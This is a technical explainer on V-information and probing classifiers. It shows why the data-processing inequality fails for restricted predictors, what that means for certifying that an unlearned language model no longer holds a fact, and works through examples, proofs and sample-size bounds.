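# V-information and the failed data-processing inequality: can missing knowledge be certified layer by layer?

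## Background: hidden states, probes and Shannon information

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds internally. Researchers record the numbers the network computes partway through its work, train a small predictor on them, and check whether it can predict some target, such as a word's part of speech or the answer to a question. Auditors can also use probing to support claims that a network lacks certain information. Suppose a company has altered a language model to try to remove a fact. An auditor probes every layer, and at layer 12 of 32 the probes find nothing. Because the later layers compute only from layer 12's output, the auditor would like to conclude that no later layer holds the fact either, whatever predictor someone uses to look for it.

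The data-processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about a target. It applies to information as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, which assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Probes are limited observers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines V-information, which counts only the information that a restricted class of predictors can use, and the inequality fails for this measure. How much a failed probe proves therefore depends on whether the auditor has measured Shannon information or V-information.

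### Hidden states and probes

A language model extends a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most current models are transformers, which compute each token through a stack of layers. The model first replaces every token of the prompt with a vector of numbers, and each layer then adds something to each vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ, with some rescaling left out, as

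h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′), where h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)).

Here h(ℓ) is a table with one column of numbers for each token position. The attention step, Attn, lets each column draw on columns at other positions, and the MLP step transforms each column separately. A hidden state, or activation, is a single column, the vector at one layer and one position. The whole table at one layer determines the table at the next, but one column alone does not, because attention can use the other columns. An auditor who probes only the last token's hidden state has therefore not examined all of the next layer's input.

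After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a chain from context to hidden state to logits to token.

A probe is a small predictor that maps hidden states to a target while the network stays fixed. The simplest common kind, the linear probe, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a vector and applies a softmax. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the parts of a probing experiment: the original model, a separate classifier, a dataset that pairs inputs with the property of interest, and a performance score. The experimenter runs the model on the labelled inputs, stores the hidden states of a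 chosen layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The score should come from held-out examples, because a probe can memorise the labels it was trained on. The score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model.

Two recent audits used probes for different tasks. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained a linear probe on each layer to predict whether an input belonged to the data that the model was supposed to forget. They scored it on held-out inputs by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random member of that data above a random non-member. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe to generate whole answers from the hidden states of one layer. It starts as a copy of the model's output matrix, and they describe it as a linear probe with one output per vocabulary token. They trained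 it on 80% of the question-and-answer pairs and scored it on the rest. In TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, the model had to forget 400 pairs about 20 of them, which leaves 80 pairs for scoring.

### Unlearning and certificates of absence

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping its other abilities intact. The strictest standard compares the changed model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) define exact unlearning as requiring that unlearning and retraining yield the same distribution of parameters, so agreement on a finite set of test prompts is not enough. This comparison is often impractical for language models, because retraining a large model costs too much and a fact may have entered through records that nobody can list. Developers instead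 adjust the existing weights, typically by raising the model's loss on a "forget set" while keeping it low on data they want to retain. Someone must then determine whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

A news question from Reisizadeh and colleagues shows the difference. It asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After unlearning by a method called negative preference optimisation, the model answered 2004, while a probe on layer 28 produced 2005. One correct year could be luck, but probes also recovered a good deal of verbatim text from the hidden states, even though the same method had cut the model's score for reproducing the news articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3.

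A hidden state can encode information that doesn't affect the output. If shifting the state in some direction adds the same constant to every logit, the softmax cancels the constant, so the token probabilities don't depend on what the network encodes along that direction.

Clean output is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is absent, and an auditor would want something stronger, such as a certificate of absence, which is a stated claim that a named class of readers cannot read a given piece of knowledge from a model. Goel and colleagues come close to proposing one. They estimate how much information about membership the original and unlearned models share, and suggest that a value near zero could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". However, their estimate comes from logistic-regression probes (linear probes for a yes-or-no target) on the final hidden layer, and they describe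 it as a lower bound. A high value is therefore reliable evidence that the models still share this information, but a low value could mean either that the information is gone or that these probes cannot extract it.

According to the unlearning survey by Xu and colleagues, a claim that knowledge has been removed must also specify in advance which routes to that knowledge it covers, under which forms of access or attack, at what later times, and how much of the knowledge may remain. The claim is unsupported if any route is untested.

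### Log loss, entropy and mutual information

To compare what two layers reveal about a target, we need a unit. Let Y be the target, and let a predictor assign a probability to each of its possible values. If the true value is y, the predictor's log loss is −log₂ p(y) bits. This is 0 bits if the predictor gave y a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave 1/2, and 2 bits if it gave 1/4. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2019) explains why log loss is used. A predictor minimises it on average by reporting the true probabilities, and it depends only on the probability assigned to the true value. Log loss is the only loss with both properties, up to rescaling and an added constant.

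The entropy of Y is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach without an observation:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The conditional entropy is the lowest average when the predictor also sees an observation X:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x).

Mutual information, or Shannon information, is the difference between them:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Chodrow illustrates these with a card from a deck in which the four suits are equally common. The best prediction of the suit gives each a probability of one quarter, with a loss of 2 bits. If the guesser hears the colour first, two suits remain, each with probability one half, and the loss falls to 1 bit. The colour therefore carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the suit. The face value carries none, because it is independent of the suit.

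Both entropies assume the best possible guesser. A worse guesser might always give hearts probability 0.9 and diamonds 0.1 on hearing "red", and spades 0.9 and clubs 0.1 on hearing "black". This guesser's average loss is about 1.74 bits. Judged by that loss, the colour would seem to carry only 0.26 bits, although it carries 1.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose now that somebody takes X, applies a function t, and passes on only t(X). The variables form a chain, Y → X → t(X), and the data-processing inequality states that

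I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

In the card example, recoding red and black as 1 and 0 keeps the one bit about the suit, and replacing both colours with the same symbol destroys it. No recoding of the colour gives more than one bit about the suit.

The proof needs one further quantity, I(Y; X | Z), which is what X still adds about Y for an observer who already has Z. It is never negative. The chain rule says that the information in a pair of variables equals the information in one of them plus what the other adds, and either can come first. With Z = t(X),

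I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X)

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z).

An observer who has X can compute Z, so Z adds no information about Y, and I(Y; Z | X) = 0. Equating the two lines then gives I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z). The last term is the information about Y lost in processing. It is at least zero, so I(Y; Z) cannot exceed I(Y; X).

The theorem requires that the observer be unrestricted and that the processing depend on Y only through X. The observer is unrestricted in that the entropies are minima over all predictors, including ones that no computer could run, and the step "can compute Z" in the proof allows any computation. A fixed function of X meets the second condition. Chodrow notes that a random process also meets it if its result is independent of Y once X is known, which includes the model's random draw of a token. The condition excludes processing that has some other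 access to Y, as a trained network may have if training has written the target into the weights of its later layers.

If both conditions hold, the auditor's reasoning is sound. Let X be the full table of hidden states at layer 12, at every position. Every later layer is a function of X, and so are the logits for the next token. If I(Y; X) = 0, then layers 13 to 32 and the token the model samples also carry no information about Y. If I(Y; X) is 0.01 bits, none of them can carry more than 0.01 bits. A predictor's average improvement in log loss over a constant guess can't exceed the mutual information, so no probe on a later layer, however complex, could beat a constant guess by more than 0.01 bits on average.

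The difficulty lies in the premise. What the auditor has is the log loss of a probe, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, work out how this relates to mutual information. A probe's average log loss is never below H(Y | X), and it exceeds that value by however far the probe's probabilities diverge from the true ones, as the overconfident card guesser's loss exceeded 1 bit by 0.74. So

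I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average log loss).

Subtracting a probe's loss from the entropy of the labels gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the hidden states and the labels. For part-of-speech tags in English text, the entropy was 3.61 bits and the best probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's hidden states carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. The auditor's argument requires an upper bound. If no probe beats a constant guess, the result is only a lower bound of zero, which holds anyway because mutual information is never negative.

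Measured values can also violate the inequality. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In principle, the word can be recovered from BERT's hidden state and its fastText vector looked up, so by the inequality fastText cannot carry more Shannon information about the tag. In Basque, however, the probes' loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. FastText appeared more informative because the probes had only a finite training set to learn from.

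Researchers have often taken low probe accuracy to mean that the information is absent. Belinkov quotes early papers that did so, one of which hedged that the property might only be "not encoded in a useful way". Barez and colleagues list the inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it fails. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for whether a stone was black or white scored 62–75%, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Ownership and whose turn it is together determine colour, so the information about colour was very probably present. But combining those two facts takes an exclusive-or, which a linear probe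 cannot compute from them.

More powerful probes would bring the estimate closer to the true mutual information, but that would not help the auditor much. Pimentel and colleagues also prove that BERT's hidden states for a sentence carry exactly as much Shannon information about a label as the sentence itself, provided that no two inputs produce the same hidden states. An observer could then recover the sentence from its hidden states, so no information is lost. The same reasoning applies to unlearning. Each question in a forget set has one right answer, so an unrestricted observer, who by definition predicts from the true joint distribution of questions and answers, can recover the question from the hidden states and the answer from the question. The mutual information therefore equals H(Y) at every layer, both in the unlearned model and in a model whose training data never contained the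 fact.

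## V-information: what a restricted reader can use

V-information, like Shannon information, is a drop in the lowest achievable log loss, but the minimum is over only the predictors that a particular observer can use.

### The definition

Xu and colleagues start from a prediction game in their 2020 paper on usable information. A player sees either an observation x or nothing (written ∅), then assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. A predictor f returns the distribution f[x] when given x and f[∅] when given no input. The predictive family V is the set of predictors the player may use, for example all linear probes on hidden states of a given size.

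V must meet one condition, called optional ignorance. If any member of V returns a distribution P for some input, V must also contain a member that returns P for every input and for ∅. The player can then always ignore the input. Linear probes meet the condition because a probe whose matrix is zero returns the same distribution for every hidden state, determined only by its added vector.

The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that V allows without the input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest with it:

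H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)].

E is the average over the true joint distribution of X and Y. The formulas use an infimum, the greatest lower bound, because V may have no single best member. Suppose a flat boundary separates two labels perfectly. Each time we double the weights of a linear probe with that boundary, its loss gets closer to 0 bits. The infimum is therefore 0, but no probe reaches it because a softmax never gives any label a probability of exactly 1.

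V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Two fair coins, A and B, are coded 0 and 1, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The pair X = (A, B) determines Y, so X and Y share 1 bit of Shannon information. On a plot of A against B, the four outcomes are the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same label. The best linear probe gives both labels probability 1/2 at every corner. Its loss is 1 bit with or without the input, so the V-information for linear probes is 0.

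For linear probes, and for any predictive family V that ends in a softmax, the V-entropy equals the label entropy H(Y), because a constant prediction can match the label frequencies. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) therefore use H(Y) as the first term of V-information in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. V-information is then H(Y) minus the lowest log loss in V, which is Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound on Shannon information, evaluated at the best probe in V. Dubois and colleagues treat it as the right quantity for a restricted predictor rather than a poor estimate of Shannon information.

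V-information describes the best predictor in the family, which need not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that have the same 1 bit of V-information relative to a shared family, although one classifies without error and the other is wrong half the time. Similarly, a hidden state may hold a bit that linear probes can read but the network's own output layer does not use.

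### Why the player must be free to ignore the input

Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative, because a player who has seen X can still make the best constant guess. It also guarantees that V-information is zero whenever X is independent of Y, because a guess that varies with an irrelevant input can't beat the best constant one. Xu and colleagues show that both properties can fail without optional ignorance.

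Suppose X and Y are independent fair coins, and the only available predictor assigns probability 1/2 to each side of Y when it has no input, but 0.9 to whichever side X shows when it has one. The loss is 1 bit without the input and about 1.74 bits with it, so the measured "information" is −0.74 bits. The estimate can also be too high if the guess without input is too restricted. Suppose Y is "yes" 90% of the time, X is pure noise, and the family allows only a 50–50 guess without input but any constant guess with it. The losses are then 1 bit and 0.47 bits, so the noise appears to carry 0.53 bits about Y. An auditor makes this second mistake by comparing a probe with a uniform guess when the labels are unbalanced.

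In practice the condition is easy to meet. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition to several inputs and gives an example of a network that violates the condition because its first layer is random and frozen. That layer mixes two inputs, so later layers can't use one without being affected by the other. A trainable first layer can give the unwanted input zero weight.

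### Special cases and properties

If V contains every predictor, V-information is Shannon information, because the two V-entropies become H(Y) and H(Y | X).

Restricting V can also yield familiar statistics. Suppose Y is a number and every predictor outputs a normal distribution with variance 1/2, centred on a linear function of x plus a constant. In nats (about 1.44 bits each), the log loss for a distribution with centre m is (y − m)² plus a constant. Without the input, the best centre is the mean of Y, and the average loss is the variance of Y plus the same constant. With the input, the lowest average loss is the variance left unexplained by linear regression, plus that constant. The V-information is the difference between these two losses, which is the explained variance, or R² times the variance of Y.

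V-information can exceed Shannon information. Suppose X and Y are jointly normal, Y has variance 100, and regression on X leaves a variance of 1 unexplained. If the reader can predict Y only with normal distributions of variance 1/2, the V-information is 99 nats, while the Shannon information is ½ ln 100, about 2.3 nats. Without X, such a distribution fits Y very badly, and most of the 99 nats come from correcting that poor fit.

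A larger family therefore need not have more V-information. Adding predictors cannot raise either V-entropy, but it can move their difference in either direction. In this example, going from narrow normal distributions to all predictors cuts V-information from 99 nats to 2.3. If the larger family offers the same constant guesses as the smaller one, the first term does not change, so V-information cannot fall. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, state the condition as a requirement that both families can model the label distribution. Softmax probes meet this condition, so zero V-information under a large family of them implies zero under every smaller family inside it. But a network with hidden layers could still read information where linear probes find zero.

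V-information also depends on direction. In the coin example, linear probes get 0 bits about Y from the pair (A, B). In the other direction, they predict which of four equally likely corners occurred, and their lowest expected log loss without the input is 2 bits. Knowing Y leaves two corners, and a linear probe can give each a probability arbitrarily close to 1/2, so Y has 1 bit of V-information about (A, B). Shannon information is 1 bit in both directions. Xu and colleagues take their example from cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. If f is such a function and V contains all predictors that run in polynomial time, X has far more V-information about f(X) than f(X) has about X.

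Finally, V-entropies do not in general add up as Shannon entropies do. The proof of the data-processing inequality needs that addition.

### What zero means, and guardedness

If I_V(X → Y) = 0, no predictor in V, trained or not, has a lower average log loss than the best constant guess. Predictors outside V may still do better. Xu and colleagues tested this by training features of personal records to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, from a family of predictors that vote by similarity to the training examples. A two-layer network still recovered the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance.

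*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that V-information for linear probes is zero, meaning that they cannot beat a constant guess, exactly when the hidden states have the same mean for every label. Equal means are sufficient because log loss is a convex function of a probe's scores, so the average loss on the examples of one label is at least the loss at their mean. If all the means coincide, the probe does no better than it would on a single fixed input, where it can only make a constant guess. In the coin example, both labels have mean (1/2, 1/2), which is the average of (0, 0) and (1, 1) and also of (0, 1) and (1, 0).

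Real hidden states will seldom have exactly zero V-information about a target, so *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) adds a tolerance ε. A representation is guarded against V with respect to a target if its V-information about that target is below ε. The paper introduced the term for concept erasure, which edits hidden states so that a classifier can no longer predict an attribute such as gender from them. An auditor who reports that a fact is unreadable at layer 12 is making a claim of the same form.

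V-information is an average, so it can stay below a small ε even when individual records leak a lot. If one record in a hundred reveals its yes-or-no label completely and the others reveal nothing, the V-information is at most 0.01 bits. A hidden state guarded to within 0.02 bits could therefore fully expose that record's label. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a pointwise version for single examples. It is the log probability that the best predictor with the input assigns to the true label, minus the log probability that the best predictor without the input assigns to it. These values average to the V-information, and an auditor can look through them for individual facts that stand out.

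Low V-information also doesn't imply low accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a predictor which always gives the right label a probability slightly above 1/2 is never wrong, yet has a log loss of almost 1 bit. They therefore define a separate, accuracy-based guardedness. For linear probes the two notions can differ widely. Suppose two labels are equally common and the hidden state is one number. For the first label it is always 0. For the second it is −1 nine times in ten and 9 the tenth time. Both means are 0, so the V-information for linear probes is exactly zero. But someone who only needs to guess the label, and doesn't need good probabilities, can use a linear rule with a cutoff at −1/2 and be right 95% of the time.

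### Why success is strong evidence and failure is weak

V-information is defined for a distribution and a whole family V of predictors, but an auditor has only a sample and a trained probe. Hewitt and colleagues describe how training approximates the infimum over V and how averaging over held-out examples approximates the average over the distribution.

The first approximation errs in a known direction. Let L be the true average log loss of the trained probe. The probe is a member of V, so L cannot be below H_V(Y | X). For softmax probes this gives

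H(Y) − L ≤ I_V(X → Y) ≤ I(Y; X).

If a probe gains half a bit over the constant guess, V-information is at least half a bit. A probe that gains nothing sets no upper bound on V-information or on Shannon information. Perhaps no member of V can predict the target better than the constant guess, or perhaps training missed one that can. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) notes that with neural networks there is no guarantee of finding the best member. Linear probes are safer in this respect because their log loss is convex in the weights, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, though they can still suffer from too few examples.

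Overfitting can also produce a false null. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the first three passes through the data, the test-set estimates of V-information were similar across the models. By the tenth pass, every model's estimate was at its lowest, although accuracy had slipped only slightly. The models had started assigning lower probability to the correct labels long before they started predicting wrong ones.

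The loss of the best constant guess, H_V(Y), also has to be estimated carefully. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by training a second model on an empty input. If that model fits the label frequencies badly, its loss is too high, and so is the estimate of V-information. Even a positive result is therefore reliable only if the baseline is well fitted. When the target has few labels, counting them gives the baseline without training a second model.

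Chance in the held-out sample can then push the estimate above or below the true value, and even below zero. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues count an input as containing no usable information if the estimate is below 0.01 bits. When they gave the language model T5 only the words shared by the two sentences in each SNLI example, it extracted 0.289 bits about the label. The claim that shared words are uninformative therefore clearly failed, though an estimate below the threshold would have been weaker evidence for the claim than this result is against it. They treat their results as judgments about a particular dataset, and say that extending them to the distribution behind it requires an error bound.

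### How sample size limits the claim

Xu and colleagues prove such a bound. Let Î_V be the V-information of the sample itself: fit the best predictors in V with and without input to N examples, and score them on those same examples. Suppose that |log f[x](y)| never exceeds B for any predictor in V. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for any δ below 1/2,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

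R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log losses, a measure of how well V can fit noise. To compute it, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each example, finds the member of V whose log losses line up best with the signs, and averages the strength of that match over many draws. R_N is high for a flexible family and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The factor is 4 because each of the two V-entropies contributes 2R_N.

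The second term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. It grows with B because a few examples with very high loss can dominate an average. If a predictor assigns the true label a probability of one in a million, for instance, the loss on that example is about 20 bits. Ordinary linear probes have no finite B, so an auditor using the theorem must limit the weights or keep the probabilities away from 0.

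For a yes-or-no target with equally common answers, and probes whose probabilities stay between 1/16 and 15/16, B = 4 bits. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.025 and √(2 ln 40) is about 2.72, so the second term is 21.7/√N bits. With 80 examples, the number of held-out pairs in the TOFU audit, the margin is 2.4 bits, which is useless for a target with only 1 bit of entropy. With 10,000 examples it is 0.22 bits. A margin of 0.01 bits takes about 4.7 million examples, and including the complexity term, which this calculation leaves out, would increase that number.

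The bound covers the worst case, and real errors may be far smaller. For a single trained probe, a held-out set gives a much tighter margin. If the probe's gain over the constant guess has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits across examples, about 3,500 examples are enough to estimate its average gain to within 0.01 bits. But that margin applies only to the probe the auditor trained, and a claim that information is absent must hold for every probe in V.

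The training loss gives some information about the other predictors in V. On average, the lowest loss that V reaches on a sample is no higher than H_V(Y | X). If the auditor knows H(Y), subtracting the training loss from it tends to overestimate V-information, while subtracting the held-out loss tends to underestimate it. When both estimates are close to zero, the auditor has evidence that no predictor in V can use X to predict Y much better.

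With hidden states of realistic size, the upper figure is often uninformative. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can perfectly separate 400 examples under any labelling, unless the points are arranged in a special way. Its training loss can then approach zero, so the upper figure equals the full entropy of the labels whatever the hidden states contain. Without further assumptions about the distribution, an audit with 400 examples can't rule out a linear probe that reads the target, although it can show that one exists.

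## How processing raises V-information, and when it cannot

More data would fix the sampling problem, but a failed probe would still prove little about later layers. Even if a layer has exactly zero V-information for linear probes, the next layer can raise it to the maximum with a single hidden unit.

### Two coins and one hidden unit

Take the two fair coins again, now written x₁ and x₂ and coded 0 and 1, with the target Y = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when they differ. Linear probes have 0 bits of V-information about Y, although the Shannon information is 1 bit. Besides the equal label means, a symmetry of the example explains the zero. With two labels, a linear probe's probabilities depend only on the difference between its scores for Y = 1 and Y = 0, also called a logit:

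z(x₁, x₂) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The probe gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Turning both coins over, so that each x becomes 1 − x, changes neither their distribution nor Y, so the probe with logit z(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂) has the same average loss as the original. The average of the two logits is the constant b + (w₁ + w₂)/2, because the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel. Log loss is convex in the logit, so a probe that always uses this constant has an average loss no higher than the original's.

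Suppose the next layer adds a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves the rest alone:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The layer outputs t(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂, h). The unit h is 1 only if both coins are 1, so x₁ + x₂ − 2h equals Y in all four cases. A linear probe on the layer's output can therefore use the logit a(x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 1/2), with any positive a.

| x₁ | x₂ | Y | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h | logit with a = 10 |
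|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 |

With a = 10, the correct label always gets probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.993. The loss is log₂(1 + e⁻⁵), about 0.01 bits, so this probe gains about 0.99 bits over the constant guess. Increasing a brings the loss as close to 0 as we like. V-information is defined by the infimum of the loss, so it is the full 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit both before and after the layer.

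Processing can even raise V-information while lowering Shannon information. Suppose the layer passes on h alone. If h = 1, Y is certainly 0. If h = 0, three cases remain, and Y is 1 in two of them, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is three quarters of that, or 0.69 bits. The layer has cut the Shannon information about Y from 1 bit to 0.31 bits, but a linear probe can use all that remains, so V-information has risen from 0 to 0.31 bits.

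*Multilayer Perceptrons*, a set of lecture slides by Cinar and Gaussier, reproduces a version of the example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The hidden layer maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point, and a linear model can then solve the problem. The layer discards which of the two coins was 1, but that information isn't needed to tell whether they differ.

The proof of the data-processing inequality fails for V-information at one step. It sets I(Y; Z | X) to zero because an observer who has X can compute Z = t(X). But a linear probe that has both coins cannot compute h, and adding h to its input raises its maximum gain from 0 bits to 1 bit.

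### Moving the layer into the probe

We can describe a probe on a layer's output as a larger probe on the layer's input. Let t be any function and V a predictive family for its outputs. For each f in V, define a predictor f∘t that applies t first and then f:

(f∘t)[x] = f[t(x)], and (f∘t)[∅] = f[∅].

V∘t is the set of all predictors f∘t with f in V. It satisfies optional ignorance because V does. If f∘t returns a distribution P, then f also returns P, so V contains a constant predictor that always returns P. Applying t first leaves that predictor unchanged, so V∘t contains it too.

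For every f in V, the loss on the processed data equals the loss of f∘t on the original data, since both formulas describe the same predictions:

E[−log₂ f[t(X)](Y)] = E[−log₂ (f∘t)[X](Y)].

The lowest values are then equal too, so H_V(Y | t(X)) = H_{V∘t}(Y | X). The losses without input also agree, because f and f∘t make the same guess when they see nothing. Subtracting gives

I_V(t(X) → Y) = I_{V∘t}(X → Y).

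Processing the data thus has the same effect on V-information as leaving the data alone and exchanging one predictive family for another. In the coin example, V∘t consists of the probes with logit

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

These are the ordinary linear probes when w₃ = 0. Other values of w₃ also allow predictors that no linear probe on the coins can reproduce, including some that compute XOR.

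The identity almost restates the definition, but it holds far beyond log loss. Williamson and Cranko (2024), in *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge*, prove it for finitely many labels and any continuous proper loss, meaning a loss that a predictor minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. They compare processing to changing the ruler used to measure information. Their theorem also covers noisy processing, where one x can lead to several outputs. They stress that the noise then averages the losses, not the predictions. Because log loss is convex, a predictor that averages the probabilities over the noise has a loss no greater than the average of the separate losses. If V contains these averaged predictors, noise cannot raise V-information.

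### The repaired inequality

Suppose that V∘t is contained in V, so that applying t and then a member of V always amounts to applying some member of V directly. V is then closed under composition with t. An infimum over a larger set can't be higher, so

H_V(Y | X) ≤ H_{V∘t}(Y | X) = H_V(Y | t(X)).

Subtracting each end from H_V(Y) gives the repaired inequality:

I_V(t(X) → Y) ≤ I_V(X → Y) whenever V∘t ⊆ V.

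If V contains every predictor, the condition holds for every t, and the result is the ordinary data-processing inequality. Otherwise, processing can raise V-information only if V∘t contains predictors that V lacks.

New predictors don't help with every target. If the target is x₁ itself, linear probes get the full bit from the coins with or without h. But if V∘t contains a predictor g that members of V cannot approximate on some finite set of inputs, then V-information rises for some target. To construct one, let X be uniform on that set and let Y have distribution g[X] given X. Since g gives the true probabilities, V∘t reaches the Shannon entropy H(Y | X), while every member of V has a loss that exceeds it by at least some fixed margin. V-information rises by the smallest of these excess losses. The inequality therefore holds for all targets only if V is closed under composition, at least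 up to approximation.

If V is approximately closed under composition with a layer t, meaning that every f∘t has a counterpart in V whose average loss is at most ε higher, the layer can raise V-information by at most ε.

*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows that the proof needs few assumptions. A decision maker sees the outcome of an experiment and chooses an action using a rule from a permitted set. If processing the outcome and then applying a permitted rule is always equivalent to applying some permitted rule to the original outcome, processing can't improve the best achievable performance. This holds for any measure of performance that depends only on how the chosen actions relate to the unknown state, including measures that aren't an average loss.

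Van Rooyen's main examples are constraints such as fairness, which work differently from the linearity constraint on probes. Suppose a rule must have equal error rates in two groups. Whether it does depends only on the actions that people in each group receive. Applying a rule after the processing t yields the same actions as applying the combined rule to the original input, so either both are fair or neither is. A fairness constraint therefore never breaks the inequality. Linearity restricts the form of the rule, which can change when we combine the rule with t, so a linearity constraint can break the inequality. In the coin example, a linear rule applied to h is not a linear rule for the coins. Van Rooyen leaves computational constraints to future work, but the theorem already covers any computational family that is closed under composition.

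Few of the families that researchers use for probing are closed in this way. Neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width are not closed under adding another nonlinear layer, because the combined network has two hidden layers. The set of ReLU networks of every finite depth and width is closed under composition with any ReLU layer. The set of all polynomial-time predictors is closed under polynomial-time processing, but predictors with a fixed time limit are not, because the processing uses some of that time. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example of processing that raises V-information, for a family of language-processing functions that cannot decrypt.

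### Why the choice of loss is not to blame

One might suspect log loss of causing the trouble, since it can punish a badly matched predictor without limit. However, the inequality holds for every loss as long as the reader may use any rule. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove this in a short lemma. Write R(Y | X) for the lowest average loss that any rule can reach from X. Then

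R(Y | t(X)) ≥ R(Y | X).

A reader who has X can compute t(X) and apply whichever rule is best for it. If the processing is random, the reader can simulate the noise. With log loss, R is the conditional entropy, and the lemma becomes Shannon's inequality. With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the lemma means that processing cannot lower the error rate of the best possible classifier. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) separately proves that case for two labels.

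Measuring information by the lowest achievable loss predates V-information. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) traces the practice to early statistical decision theory and David Blackwell's method of comparing experiments, and proves that many familiar properties of Shannon information hold for an arbitrary loss.

When the reader is restricted to linear rules, the coins violate the inequality under all the usual losses. With zero-one loss, the best linear rule on the coins is right in three of the four cases, and the hidden unit cuts the error rate from 25% to 0. With squared error, the best linear rule predicts 1/2 for Y in every case, and the hidden unit cuts the average loss from 1/4 to 0. An unrestricted reader has no loss before or after the layer, so the restriction on the reader causes the violation.

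The unrestricted inequality also limits how much a layer can add. For softmax probes, V-information never exceeds Shannon information, so

I_V(t(X) → Y) ≤ I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

The rise in V-information is therefore at most I(Y; X) − I_V(X → Y), the Shannon information that V could not use before the processing. For the coins this was 1 bit, and the hidden unit made all of it usable.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) contains a result of similar form. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of candidate labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, and a more informative feature should make the set smaller. Zhang and Bates prove that a degraded copy of a feature shrinks the sets by no more than the original feature does, apart from two error terms. One is the excess loss of the model that uses the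 original feature over the best possible predictor. The other comes from the limited number of examples used to set the cutoff. They warn that these terms can make the degraded feature look more informative than the original.

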